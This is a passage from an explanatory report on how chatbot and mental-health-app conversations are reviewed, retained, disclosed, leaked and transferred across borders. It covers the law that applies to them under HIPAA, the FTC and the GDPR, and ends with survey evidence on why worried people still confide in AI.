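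Rijo describes a case in which OpenAI gave the FBI information about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son, and the FBI forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation, without ChatGPT's replies. A therapist who heard such a plan might also have had to warn someone, as Gene Chase's psychiatrist did, but would have met the man and could have asked him what he meant.

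Since May 2026, adults who use ChatGPT have been able to name one trusted person whom OpenAI may contact if its software, and then its reviewers, find a serious risk of self-harm, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026). Parents who link their accounts to a teenager's can receive similar alerts. Naming a contact is optional, but OpenAI's software still scans the conversations of users who don't name one.

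Google's practice matters more for a message as ordinary as the man's, because its reviewers may read conversations that contain no sign of danger. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, read a subset of chats to assess and improve Gemini's answers. Google tells users not to enter "confidential information that you wouldn’t want a reviewer to see", but this advice is harder to follow for someone who wants to talk about a panic attack than for someone drafting a business plan. Turning off the Keep Activity setting stops this kind of review, though Google's staff may still read chats for safety reasons.

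Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to contractors. This almost completely protects someone who asked for a soup recipe, but it does less for someone describing his troubles, because he is likely to mention his wife's name, his employer and the station where he got off, which could identify him.

Two ChatGPT users have alleged in a proposed class action that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI may argue that users did consent, as it has before. MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026) describes its argument that a user consented to the alleged disclosure of her prompts by accepting its privacy policy. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a system designed to detect misuse while shielding sensitive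 conversations, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026).

### Training

OpenAI may also train future models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user turns off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. Turning it off does not affect data that OpenAI has already used. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) reports that some users found the setting back on after an app update or a change of plan. These reports come from forum posts, and several European users replied that their setting had stayed off, so it is hard to say how common the problem is. The setting is still worth checking now and then.

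Anthropic moved to a similar system for Claude in September 2025. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, explains that the company had previously trained on chats only if users turned the setting on, and now does so unless they turn it off. Anthropic reserved the right to use conversations that its systems flag for safety review or that users report, even if users opted out, according to policy wording recorded in May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies.

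Users can share more than they intend by pressing a feedback button. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years if a user gives a thumbs up or down. Feedback to Google can send the previous 24 hours of chats to human reviewers, even if Keep Activity is off. Someone who presses thumbs up because a reply calmed him down has probably caused the conversation to be stored for years longer.

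Among the 12 mental health apps whose policies mention outside AI providers, the makers of Wysa, Replika and Stoic rule out training on users' content, the makers of Noah, Pi and Rosebud allow it, and the other six policies do not address it. Rosebud's maker also reserves the right to sell anonymised datasets it builds from users' content, and offers no way to opt out.

Training a model on a chat exposes the user less directly than having a person read it. One sentence about a train, mixed in with so much other text, will usually leave no trace that anyone could find. But models sometimes reproduce rare passages from their training text word for word, and Georgiou and colleagues note that users have no meaningful way to remove specific information from a trained model. Deleting a chat therefore doesn't remove anything the model has already learned from it.

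### Deletion and court orders

The three largest general-purpose chatbots differ most in what they keep after a user thinks a conversation is gone. The table draws on Carter's summary of OpenAI's rules in December 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's notice.

| | Ordinary chats | Private mode | What can last longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Temporary Chat: up to 30 days, no training | Chats that OpenAI needs for security or legal reasons, or has already de-identified |
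| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Temporary chat: 72 hours, no training | Chats that human reviewers have read: up to three years |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Incognito chat: no training | Flagged chats: up to two years. De-identified training data: up to five years |

Google deletes temporary chats the soonest, but it can keep a reviewed Gemini chat for years after the user's own copy is gone. Anthropic keeps the safety scores of flagged chats for up to seven years. These terms change often. ConductAtlas (2026) logged revisions to Anthropic's privacy policy in June and September 2026.

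Deleting data from a mental health app can be awkward, because users may have to tell a stranger that they used it. Only 7 of the 25 audited apps let users delete their data inside the app, while 19 had them send an email. The makers of two apps said the data could not be deleted.

A court can override any of these promises. In 2025, a federal court in New York hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business customers who built on OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the education plan, or customers with zero data retention, for whom there was nothing to preserve. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to users. Its obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it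 still holds some conversations from April to September of that year.

A user who told ChatGPT about her marriage that June and deleted the chat the next morning had nothing to do with the dispute, but OpenAI may have kept the chat because a newspaper wanted evidence about its articles. Carter reports that in January 2026 a court upheld a further order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs about 20 million de-identified chats. A protective order restricts what the plaintiffs can do with them, and any one user's chat is unlikely to be among them. The case is still a good reason not to treat a promise of deletion as a guarantee.

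### Leaks from a clinic and from apps

The worst known leak of this kind occurred in human therapy. Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, kept its therapists' notes in an electronic patient database. In 2020, a hacker who had copied the database demanded a ransom. The company refused, and the notes of more than 33,000 patients were exposed. Patients also received individual demands for money to keep their secrets private. Georgiou and colleagues report that many were severely traumatised and that a few killed themselves.

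No chatbot was involved, and the therapists' professional duty of confidentiality did not secure the database. Someone who avoids chatbots for fear of hackers has the same reason to ask how a human therapist stores notes, since brief notes on paper offer protection that a large clinic's computer system may not. Chatbots create a fuller record, however. A therapist might write "panic on train, left early", while a chatbot company has every message from both sides and the time it was sent.

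In early 2026, a security researcher called Harry found that he could read the database of Chat & Ask AI, a "wrapper" app that lets people use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through another company's interface. Its Turkish developer, Codeway, claims more than 50 million users. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that Harry had access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and that he analysed a sample of a million messages. The files held users' complete chat histories, including the names they had given their chatbots. Some users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly or wanted help writing a suicide note.

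Codeway had made a well-known mistake in setting up its Firebase storage, which let almost anyone register as an authorised user and reach the data without breaking any encryption. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that Codeway fixed the problem across its apps within hours of being told, and that Harry found the same kind of fault in 103 of 200 iPhone apps he scanned. The quick fix does not show that nobody had looked at the data earlier. The leak came from Codeway's storage, not from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so OpenAI's privacy policy would not have told someone using a ChatGPT model in the app how Codeway stored their messages.

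Oversecured's *Security Researchers Find Vulnerabilities in Mental Health Apps* (2026) reports that the firm scanned ten mental health apps and found flaws in some that could let other apps on the same phone intercept conversations with an AI therapist. Android apps pass messages to each other, and careful developers specify which app should receive each message. Some of the scanned apps sent messages without specifying a recipient, so a free torch app with hidden code could register to receive them and forward them to a criminal.

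Oversecured sells security scanning and ends its post by offering a free trial, so it has a commercial interest in developers worrying about security. It withheld the technical details because developers had not yet fixed the flaws, which is responsible but prevents anyone from checking its work. The firm described a possible attack and did not report that anyone had carried one out. The general finding is still plausible. A 2022 academic study by Iwaya and colleagues, who were not selling a scanner, found critical security risks in 20 of 27 mental health apps, as cited by Georgiou and colleagues.

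### Why American health privacy law rarely applies

HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, applies only to certain organisations, not to all health information. Moen (2026), in *ai therapy apps and your privacy*, published on an app maker's website, explains that it binds health plans, clearinghouses that process insurance claims, and healthcare providers who bill electronically. It also binds contractors that handle patients' information for these organisations. If the man tells his psychologist about the train and she bills his insurer, HIPAA covers her record of it. If he types the same words into ChatGPT on his own account, HIPAA does not apply, because OpenAI is not treating or insuring him.

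HIPAA coverage depends largely on who provides the chatbot, not on how therapeutic it is. A hospital that gives its patients a chatbot generally has to bring the chatbot company under HIPAA by contract, but a person who downloads the same product from an app store usually has no such protection. Some human therapists are also outside HIPAA, such as those who take only cash and never bill electronically, but they still have a professional duty of confidentiality.

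Data brokers can legally sell information about people's mental health. In a 2023 study cited by Georgiou and colleagues, Kim found 11 brokers willing to sell lists of people by condition, including depression and anxiety, for as little as 20 cents per person. Most mental health apps are outside HIPAA, so the law does not stop data from their trackers reaching such brokers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, fills part of the gap. It can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, including breaking a promise of privacy. Its best-known such case was against BetterHelp, an online service that connects people with human therapists. BetterHelp promised to keep users' information private but shared sensitive data with Facebook, Snapchat and Pinterest for advertising. In 2023 it agreed to pay $7.8 million. The FTC has also obtained orders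 against GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts, and Cerebral, which offers mental health care online.

The FTC usually acts after users' information has been shared, and its case is strongest when a company promised more privacy than it delivered. Several of the apps in the 2026 audit could face such a case, because their makers told new users that their answers were "private" or "confidential" while including trackers that their policies did not name. A company that plainly discloses that it shares data is harder to pursue for deception, even if hardly anyone reads the disclosure.

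The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule also requires makers of many health apps outside HIPAA to notify users of a breach. The updated rule, which took effect on 29 July 2024, counts sharing data without permission as a breach, as well as hacking. The FTC wrote it with personal health records in mind, so it fits an app that tracks moods and medication better than it fits ChatGPT. Some states go further. Utah, for instance, generally forbids suppliers of mental health chatbots to sell or share what users type.

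None of these rules makes a conversation privileged. The privilege from *Jaffee v. Redmond* covers licensed therapists, and a chatbot has no licence. Suppose the man ends up in a lawsuit with his employer, whose lawyers want to know why he was late so often. A judge could order him to hand over relevant ChatGPT conversations, but could not normally make his psychologist disclose what he told her. Lawyers can also seek records from the company. OpenAI's policy allows disclosure when the law requires it or when the company decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms.

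In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled on a similar question about legal advice. A man facing fraud charges had used Claude to prepare material about his defence, and the judge held in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney–client privilege did not protect it. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy left users with no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. This was one trial judge's decision and did not concern therapy, but both reasons would easily apply there, since a chatbot isn't a therapist either and people confide in it under the same kind of policy. In *Jaffee*, the Supreme Court extended psychotherapist privilege from psychiatrists and psychologists to licensed social workers, so courts could in principle extend it again, but including an unlicensed product would be a bigger step.

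### What the privacy settings can and cannot do

AI companies can fairly say that users have some controls that therapy patients lack. Users may be able to have their chats deleted within a month or use an incognito mode, while patients generally can't get either from a psychologist. Whether a particular setting helps depends on who the user fears will see the conversation.

ChatGPT's locked chats, which OpenAI introduced in October 2026, hide selected conversations behind a PIN. They are a good option for someone worried about a spouse picking up their phone. But they do not change how OpenAI stores the conversations or whether it trains on them (Tronco, *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, 2026), and they are not end-to-end encrypted (The News International, *ChatGPT Locked Chats add pin protection for private conversations*, 2026). The name makes it easy to assume, wrongly,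 that OpenAI cannot access a locked chat.

Temporary chats offer more protection. They don't appear in the user's history, create memories or get used for training, which removes most of the ways the sentence about the train could later embarrass him. OpenAI may still have a copy for up to 30 days, and can keep it longer for safety or legal reasons. Temporary chats also have a drawback for emotional support. The chatbot has no memory of earlier conversations, so it can't take into account that this was his third panic attack this month, and he has to explain himself again each time.

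Opting out of training keeps a user's words out of future models, but the conversation stays in the user's history and on the company's servers, where reviewers, hackers and courts can still reach it. Opting out is worth doing, but it does not address most of the fears people describe to researchers, which are about somebody reading what they wrote.

OpenAI announced a separate health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, which keeps health conversations, files and memories apart from other chats and out of model training. This should stop a user's remark about panic attacks from surfacing when he plans a holiday. It does not make OpenAI a healthcare provider under HIPAA or make the conversation legally privileged. It also works only for people who recognize something as health information before they say it. Someone who asks about train times and ends up describing his fear of trains is probably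 still in an ordinary chat.

A user would remove far more of the risk by running a model on his own computer. If the software works entirely offline, no company receives his conversations, so hackers can't steal them from its servers, its staff can't review them, it can't use them for training, and lawyers can't subpoena them from it. He can partly test this by turning off his internet connection, since a model that runs on his computer will still reply. However, the app could still contain trackers that send data when the connection returns.

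The conversation would also remain on the computer unless he deleted it. His wife might open it, malware might copy it, an automatic backup might upload it to a cloud service, or a court could order him to produce it. For someone who mainly fears that the person he lives with will read it, a temporary chat on a company's server may be safer than a local file. A model small enough for a home computer is usually less capable than the largest ones. And if he wrote that he wanted to die, he might get a reply urging him to call a crisis line, but no company could contact the person he trusts.

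## When conversations are stored or processed in another country

Suppose a trainee teacher in Leipzig tells a wellness app that she has been depressed since February, and that some mornings she sits in her car outside the school and can't make herself go in. The Swedish company that makes the app has no language model of its own, so it sends her words to an American company, which runs its model on rented computers in a data centre near Osaka. She gets a kind reply within seconds, and nothing on the screen mentions Sweden, the United States or Japan.

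Chains like this arise because few app makers can afford to train a model, and model companies rent much of their computing power. A chain can also include companies in countries where no files are stored. If the Swedish company kept all its chats in Frankfurt but hired a firm in India to fix faults, a technician in Bangalore could open the teacher's message. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of Europe's national privacy regulators, counts this as a transfer because a company outside Europe has access to the data. It would not count if one of the Swedish company's own employees opened the message on a business trip to Bangalore, since no other company would have received it.

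In the best-known case of this kind, the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 over transfers to China, where staff could open European users' data stored on servers elsewhere. TikTok challenged the decision. BlnBDI's *TikTok muss Nutzer:innen über Datenübermittlungen nach China informieren* (2025), a press release from Berlin's data protection commissioner, reports that the transfers were continuing that December while the courts considered the challenge, but that TikTok had to tell its users about them. A promise to keep data in Europe therefore offers little protection unless it also covers who can access the data from elsewhere.

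### Who is responsible at each step

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the Swedish company is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the teacher's data. She can ask it for a copy of her messages or tell it to delete them, and it can't refer her to the data centre in Osaka instead. The American company is normally a "processor", which may use her words only as the Swedish company instructs. If it also trained its own models on them, it would become a controller for that purpose and need its own legal ground. The data centre's owner is a further processor. The American company needs the Swedish company's permission to use the data centre and is responsible for the owner's failures.

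The Swedish company must tell the teacher who will receive her data, or at least what kinds of recipient. It must also tell her whether the data will leave the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and which legal safeguard it relies on. She might read that the company uses "AI service providers" outside Europe and relies on "standard contractual clauses". That wording could well be legally sufficient without telling her that her message goes to Osaka.

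### The European rules on sending health data abroad

Under the GDPR, a message about depression is health data, a specially protected category that companies may not process unless an exception applies. A clinic can rely on the exception for treatment by professionals who are bound to secrecy. A wellness app usually can't, so it asks for explicit consent, typically with a box to tick at sign-up.

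Ticking that box allows the Swedish company to handle the message, but does not by itself allow the company to send it to the United States. For that it needs one of several further legal routes. (Sending it from Leipzig to Stockholm needs none, because the law treats the whole Economic Area as one territory.)

The simplest route is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that another country's protection of personal data is essentially equivalent to Europe's. Companies can then send data there much as they would within the EU. Japan has had such a decision since 2019, so the Osaka data centre is legally one of the easier parts of the chain. The United States has a partial one, covering only companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, and China has none.

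Without an adequacy decision, companies mostly use standard contractual clauses, which are terms written by the Commission that bind the foreign recipient to European standards and that users can enforce themselves. Because a contract can't bind a foreign government, a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice also requires the company sending the data to check whether the other country's surveillance laws would prevent the recipient from following the clauses. If they would, the company must stop sending data.

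The last route is the user's explicit consent to the transfer itself, after the company has warned her of the risks of sending data to a country without these protections. Regulators read this exception narrowly. It might suit a single medical file that a patient wants a specialist abroad to see, but it is a poor basis for an app that exports every message from every user. Weighing another country's surveillance law is also a lot to ask of a depressed person at sign-up.

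### Whether the EU–US framework will last

The Court of Justice has struck down two earlier data-transfer arrangements with the United States, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because of American surveillance and the lack of any effective remedy for Europeans. The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems brought the cases that led to both judgments. The present framework dates from 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it, and the court refused in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). His appeal is pending.

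On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the FTC without cause. This created a new problem for the framework, because the FTC polices the privacy promises of companies that join it and EU law requires independent oversight. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published by Schrems's organisation noyb, counted 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision and called on the Commission to withdraw it. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) judged the transfer regime to be in peril and a repair unlikely. The regulators' letter of 31 July, EDPB's *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), was more guarded and asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the adequacy decision.

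In *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, Christakis, Propp and Swire answer part of this criticism by pointing out that the FTC has never had authority over intelligence agencies. Europeans who suspect American surveillance can complain to a separate body, the Data Protection Review Court, whose judges the attorney general may remove only for cause. That protection comes from the government's own regulation, whereas the Supreme Court struck down a limit imposed by Congress. The three writers also say companies could still send data under standard contractual clauses even if the framework were invalidated because of the FTC.

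Their argument about the ruling is convincing, but it doesn't show that the protection will last. The review court depends on an executive order and a regulation. Schrems's organisation objects that the president can change the order at any moment. Christakis and colleagues reply that the government must obey its regulation while it is in force and can repeal it only through a public, reasoned procedure. Both could be right, since revoking an order is much quicker than repealing a regulation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which does deal with surveillance, has lost members too, like the FTC. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) covers the legal fight over President Trump's dismissal of two board members without cause.

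The framework remains in force for now. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026, and that officials on both sides expected it to survive. Schrems was preparing a new challenge but had not filed it. The Swedish company can therefore lawfully send the teacher's message to an American provider that has joined the framework, though signing the standard clauses as well would be prudent.

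### How the American and Chinese rules differ

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR's transfer rules. But for national security reasons, a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts access to Americans' sensitive data by six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, regulates exports of personal data to every foreign country, though the government relaxed the detailed requirements in 2024.

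| | When it applies | What it requires for health data | The user's consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Personal data goes to any country outside the Economic Area | An adequacy decision, safeguards such as standard clauses, or a narrow exception | Can be enough in exceptional cases |
| United States | One of the six countries, or a person or company tied to it, gets access to health data on more than 10,000 Americans | No sales of the data. Vendor, employment and investment deals only under set security requirements | Makes no difference |
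| China | Personal data leaves China, with some exemptions | A standard contract or certification for fewer than 10,000 people a year. A government security assessment from 10,000 upwards | Usually needed as well |

Under the rule, an American therapy app with 50,000 users could not sell their chats to a company in Shanghai, even if the chats were anonymised or encrypted. The app could hire the company to analyse them only if it met security requirements meant to keep the company from seeing usable data. But an American who types the same things straight into a Chinese chatbot is largely outside the rule, because its ban on data sales does not cover a company that collects data directly from the people concerned.

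The Chinese law is stricter than the European one about exporting data on the basis of consent. A company must get separate consent for the export and give the foreign recipient's name and contact details, not just a category such as "AI service providers". The law also bars companies from handing data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, but these rules don't limit what the Chinese authorities can demand.

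### What regulators found at DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a chatbot from a company in Hangzhou, became popular worldwide in January 2025. Three regulators dealt with it over the same worry, with different results.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to European law. Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, confirms that the app was gone but notes that the website still worked for people who had already registered. The privacy policy was only in English, did not give a legal basis for each use of data, and said that DeepSeek stored the data in China. The Garante treated that storage as a breach of the GDPR's security requirements. It also found that DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU, and immediately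 banned it from processing the data of people in Italy.

The Garante acted within two days, based on the policy and a reply that the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) called "entirely unsatisfactory". The Garante had not inspected DeepSeek's servers, so the order shows that DeepSeek ignored its legal duties but not what happened to anyone's chats.

*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes an inquiry by South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission that began within weeks of DeepSeek's launch there. DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025 at the commission's request. In April the commission reported that the company had sent personal data to firms in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent. The data included what people typed, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company in the same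 group as TikTok. DeepSeek said it did this for security and to improve the interface. The commission considered it unnecessary to send the full text, and DeepSeek blocked new transfers from 10 April.

The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete what Volcano had received, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April with a Korean privacy policy and a way to opt out of training. Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it accepted them only in part. The company had reason to cooperate. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* reports that the same regulator had ordered the deletion of an AI model in an earlier case over an illegal transfer of data to China by the payment service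 Kakao Pay.

Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop the transfers or make them lawful. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, according to BlnBDI's *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025). Both companies declined to remove the app. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether app stores should have to judge complex privacy disputes.

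The commissioner's legal argument also drew criticism. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, points out that under the EDPB's guidelines a "transfer" requires an exporter subject to the GDPR and a separate recipient outside Europe. Someone in Berlin who types into DeepSeek sends the words to China herself, so no company has exported them and the transfer rules do not apply. Oddly, those rules protect the teacher's message when a Swedish company sends it abroad, but not when she gives it directly to a company in Hangzhou. The GDPR's other duties still apply, including security and a lawful basis. Kamp may also be right about a later step, because the press release describes DeepSeek passing data on to Chinese processors, and the guidelines treat it as a transfer when a foreign company subject to the GDPR hands data to another company outside Europe.

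DeepSeek appointed an EU representative in May 2025, after the Greek regulator pressed it to, and has since rewritten its privacy policy for Europeans. In January 2026, it still stored their data in China, Italy's ban remained in force, and Germans could still download the app.

### Spying, legal remedies and security

People who say "I don't want my data going to China" can have at least three different fears, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

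One worry is that a foreign government will read the conversation. Kamp cited the extensive rights of Chinese authorities to data held by Chinese companies, and the Court of Justice twice found American surveillance law incompatible with European rights. These findings concern what governments are allowed to do, and neither the Italian order nor the Berlin press release reports a case of officials reading someone's chats. The trainee teacher is an unlikely target, but much more is at stake for a Chinese student in Leipzig who tells DeepSeek that she hasn't slept since the police questioned her brother in Chengdu.

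People may also fear having nobody to complain to, whether or not a government is spying on them. If a foreign company ignores a request to delete a conversation, the user may have no practical way to make it comply. Luxembourg's regulator warned in February 2025 that people would find it "difficult, if not impossible" to exercise their rights against DeepSeek if it had no EU representative. Formal remedies can also be weak. Someone who complains to the Data Protection Review Court about American surveillance gets an answer that neither confirms nor denies that she was watched.

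The third fear is poor security. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database containing more than a million lines of records, including chat histories. The exposure is a good reason to distrust DeepSeek's early security, but only weak evidence against foreign storage in general. The Vastaamo notes leaked from a Finnish company, and a large American cloud company might well have protected them better.

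It also matters whether people object to where a model was developed or to where it runs. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so a German clinic could run one on its own computers and send nothing to China. That would address concerns about foreign government access and the lack of legal remedy, but security would then depend on the clinic's IT staff.

### What users think about foreign storage

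The surveys of hesitation described earlier covered AI, or privacy in general, and did not compare domestic with foreign storage. Any conclusions about storage location and mental health therefore have to be inferred from other kinds of data and from what people download.

Many Americans express concern about Chinese ownership when pollsters ask about it. In a May 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 59% said TikTok was a threat to national security. But a video app collects different information from a chatbot, and someone can see TikTok as a threat to the country without worrying about her own data.

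People's behaviour suggests less concern. DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart within days of its launch. The Garante found that the privacy policy at the time disclosed storage in China, although Christakis says that version didn't mention it. Few users will have read the policy. Even Pentagon staff used the chatbot for about two days before the department blocked it. Christakis and Raj report that worldwide downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after the launch, while regulators were issuing their warnings.

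These figures are weak evidence that people don't mind. DeepSeek was free and new, and most of its first users were presumably trying it out rather than confiding in it. Its share is highest in China (89%), where it is the domestic option, and is also high in Russia, Belarus and Cuba, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. In the West its share has stayed low. Christakis and Raj credit the regulators, but users' distrust and strong American competition could also have contributed.

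In 2021, engineers at a Chinese affiliate of LINE, Japan's main messaging app, were found to have had access to Japanese users' data. Government offices suspended their use of LINE and the company cut off the access, but the app remained the most popular in the country. People had a strong reason to stay because their friends and families were on it. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can leave it without losing touch with anyone, so a chatbot company may lose more users to distrust than LINE did.

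A proper test would give people the same app with the same replies, tell some that the server is in their own country and others that it is abroad, and record how much each person discloses about a low period. It would also need to vary the company's nationality separately. Otherwise, a German who held back from "a Chinese app with servers in China" might be reacting to the server's location, the company's nationality or China in general.

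### Misuse closer to home

Keeping data in the user's own country mainly makes it easier to get a remedy if a company mishandles it. A German regulator can inspect and fine a company in Munich, and a German court can order it to pay damages. Local storage does little to stop hackers, and it doesn't prevent a company from selling or sharing the data. BetterHelp, for example, is an American company that shared users' data with other American companies.

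Whether domestic storage protects someone depends on which government she fears. Most trainee teachers in Germany hope to become civil servants. Before they can, a public medical officer examines them and may ask about their mental health, so some put off therapy. The teacher in Leipzig may not care much whether an intelligence analyst in Virginia or Beijing could read about her mornings in the car. Her own state employs the people who could keep her out of the career she has trained for, so a server in Osaka might seem safer to her.

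## Why worried people still confide in chatbots

Many people give private information to an AI despite worrying about privacy. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in late February and early March 2026. It found that 77% were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Among the 32% who had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, 41% had uploaded their own medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes.

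These figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the 77% is a share of all adults and uploaders make up only 13% of adults. Most uploaders are also concerned. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 65% of the people who had shared medical information with an AI were concerned about its privacy, so about 8 in every 100 adults have uploaded something and are worried about it. These figures imply that about 79% of the remaining adults are concerned, so uploaders are a little less likely to be worried than everyone else.

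Those 8 in 100 aren't necessarily inconsistent either. Only a quarter of uploaders were "very" concerned, and someone can be somewhat concerned about car crashes and still drive to work. KFF asked whether people had ever uploaded anything, so some may have started worrying afterwards.

Fewer people use AI for mental health. In the same poll, 16% of adults had asked AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, and 9% had talked through personal concerns with it as they might with a companion. Health Populi's *Consumers Using AI for Health* (2026) reports a KFF finding that only 23% of all adults trusted AI to give reliable information about mental health. Trust was much higher among people who had used AI for mental health (62%) than among those who hadn't (16%). These figures measure trust in the chatbot's accuracy, and someone can think a chatbot gives good advice without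 trusting the company to keep her secrets.

### The privacy calculus

A common explanation for this behaviour is the privacy calculus, the theory that people weigh what they expect to gain from a disclosure against what it might cost them. *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant’s Gender*, a study of automated phone calls to new mothers in China, credits the theory to Culnan in 1999 and the underlying idea to Laufer and Wolfe. In its simplest form, a person discloses when

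*B* > *p* × *L*

where *B* is the benefit she expects, *p* is how likely she thinks it is that the disclosure will harm her, and *L* is how much she thinks she would lose if it did.

Suppose a nurse has started drinking before her night shifts and wants to tell a chatbot about it. She would pay $20 for the relief of telling someone tonight. If her employer found out, she would lose $50,000 in earnings, and she puts the chance of that at 1 in 10,000. Her expected loss is $5, which is less than $20, so she types the message. The table shows how her decision changes with her circumstances. All the numbers are invented.

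| | *B* | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | Does she tell the chatbot? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To begin with | $20 | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $5 | Yes |
| She reads about a data leak | $20 | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $50 | No |
| After the leak, she leaves out her name and hospital | $15 | 1 in 5,000 | $50,000 | $10 | Yes |
| There was no leak, but she realises she could lose her licence for good | $20 | 1 in 10,000 | $300,000 | $30 | No |
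| There was no leak, and her sister is awake and would listen | $3 | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $5 | No |

In the last row, *B* falls because it measures how much better the chatbot is than her next best option. She is as lonely and ashamed as before, but she can now get most of the relief elsewhere.

People don't do this sum before typing, and the nurse can't know whether *p* is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. That uncertainty matters because her decision flips at 1 in 2,500. The formula also leaves out people who would feel exposed because a company had their words, even if no harm followed. It still helps show which part of the decision a finding affects. For example, *The conflict between need and fear* applies it to depressed students. Depression can raise both sides of the inequality, because students in distress have more to gain from help but could also lose friends and reputation in a leak.

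### What people gain by telling a machine

Shame can make a chatbot more attractive by making the human alternatives worse. In *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 users of Ash, a therapy chatbot. Of these, 395 wrote about why they had never seen a mental health professional, or about their experience if they had. The researchers recorded whether each of them mentioned shame or stigma, trouble getting a therapist, or cost.

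People who mentioned shame rated Ash's helpfulness 0.45 points higher on a five-point scale than people who didn't, and those who mentioned access rated it 0.31 points higher. Mentioning cost made no clear difference. Both effects were modest, and shame accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ratings.

The study also needs careful reading because three of its four authors have ties to Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. Stamatis and Hull work there, and Slingshot partly funds Malgaroli's research. The company would benefit from a finding that Ash suits people who are too ashamed to see a therapist.

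The survey's design could produce the same finding. It asked people who had never had therapy why they hadn't, but invited people who had been in therapy to share any other thoughts about their experience with professionals. The effect of shame appeared only among people who had been in therapy (0.62 points, compared with 0.03 among those who hadn't). Someone who uses an open question to describe feeling judged by a therapist probably already prefers the alternative, so the result may partly reflect bad experiences of therapy. The paper also describes its sample as 63% women in one table and 63% men in another.

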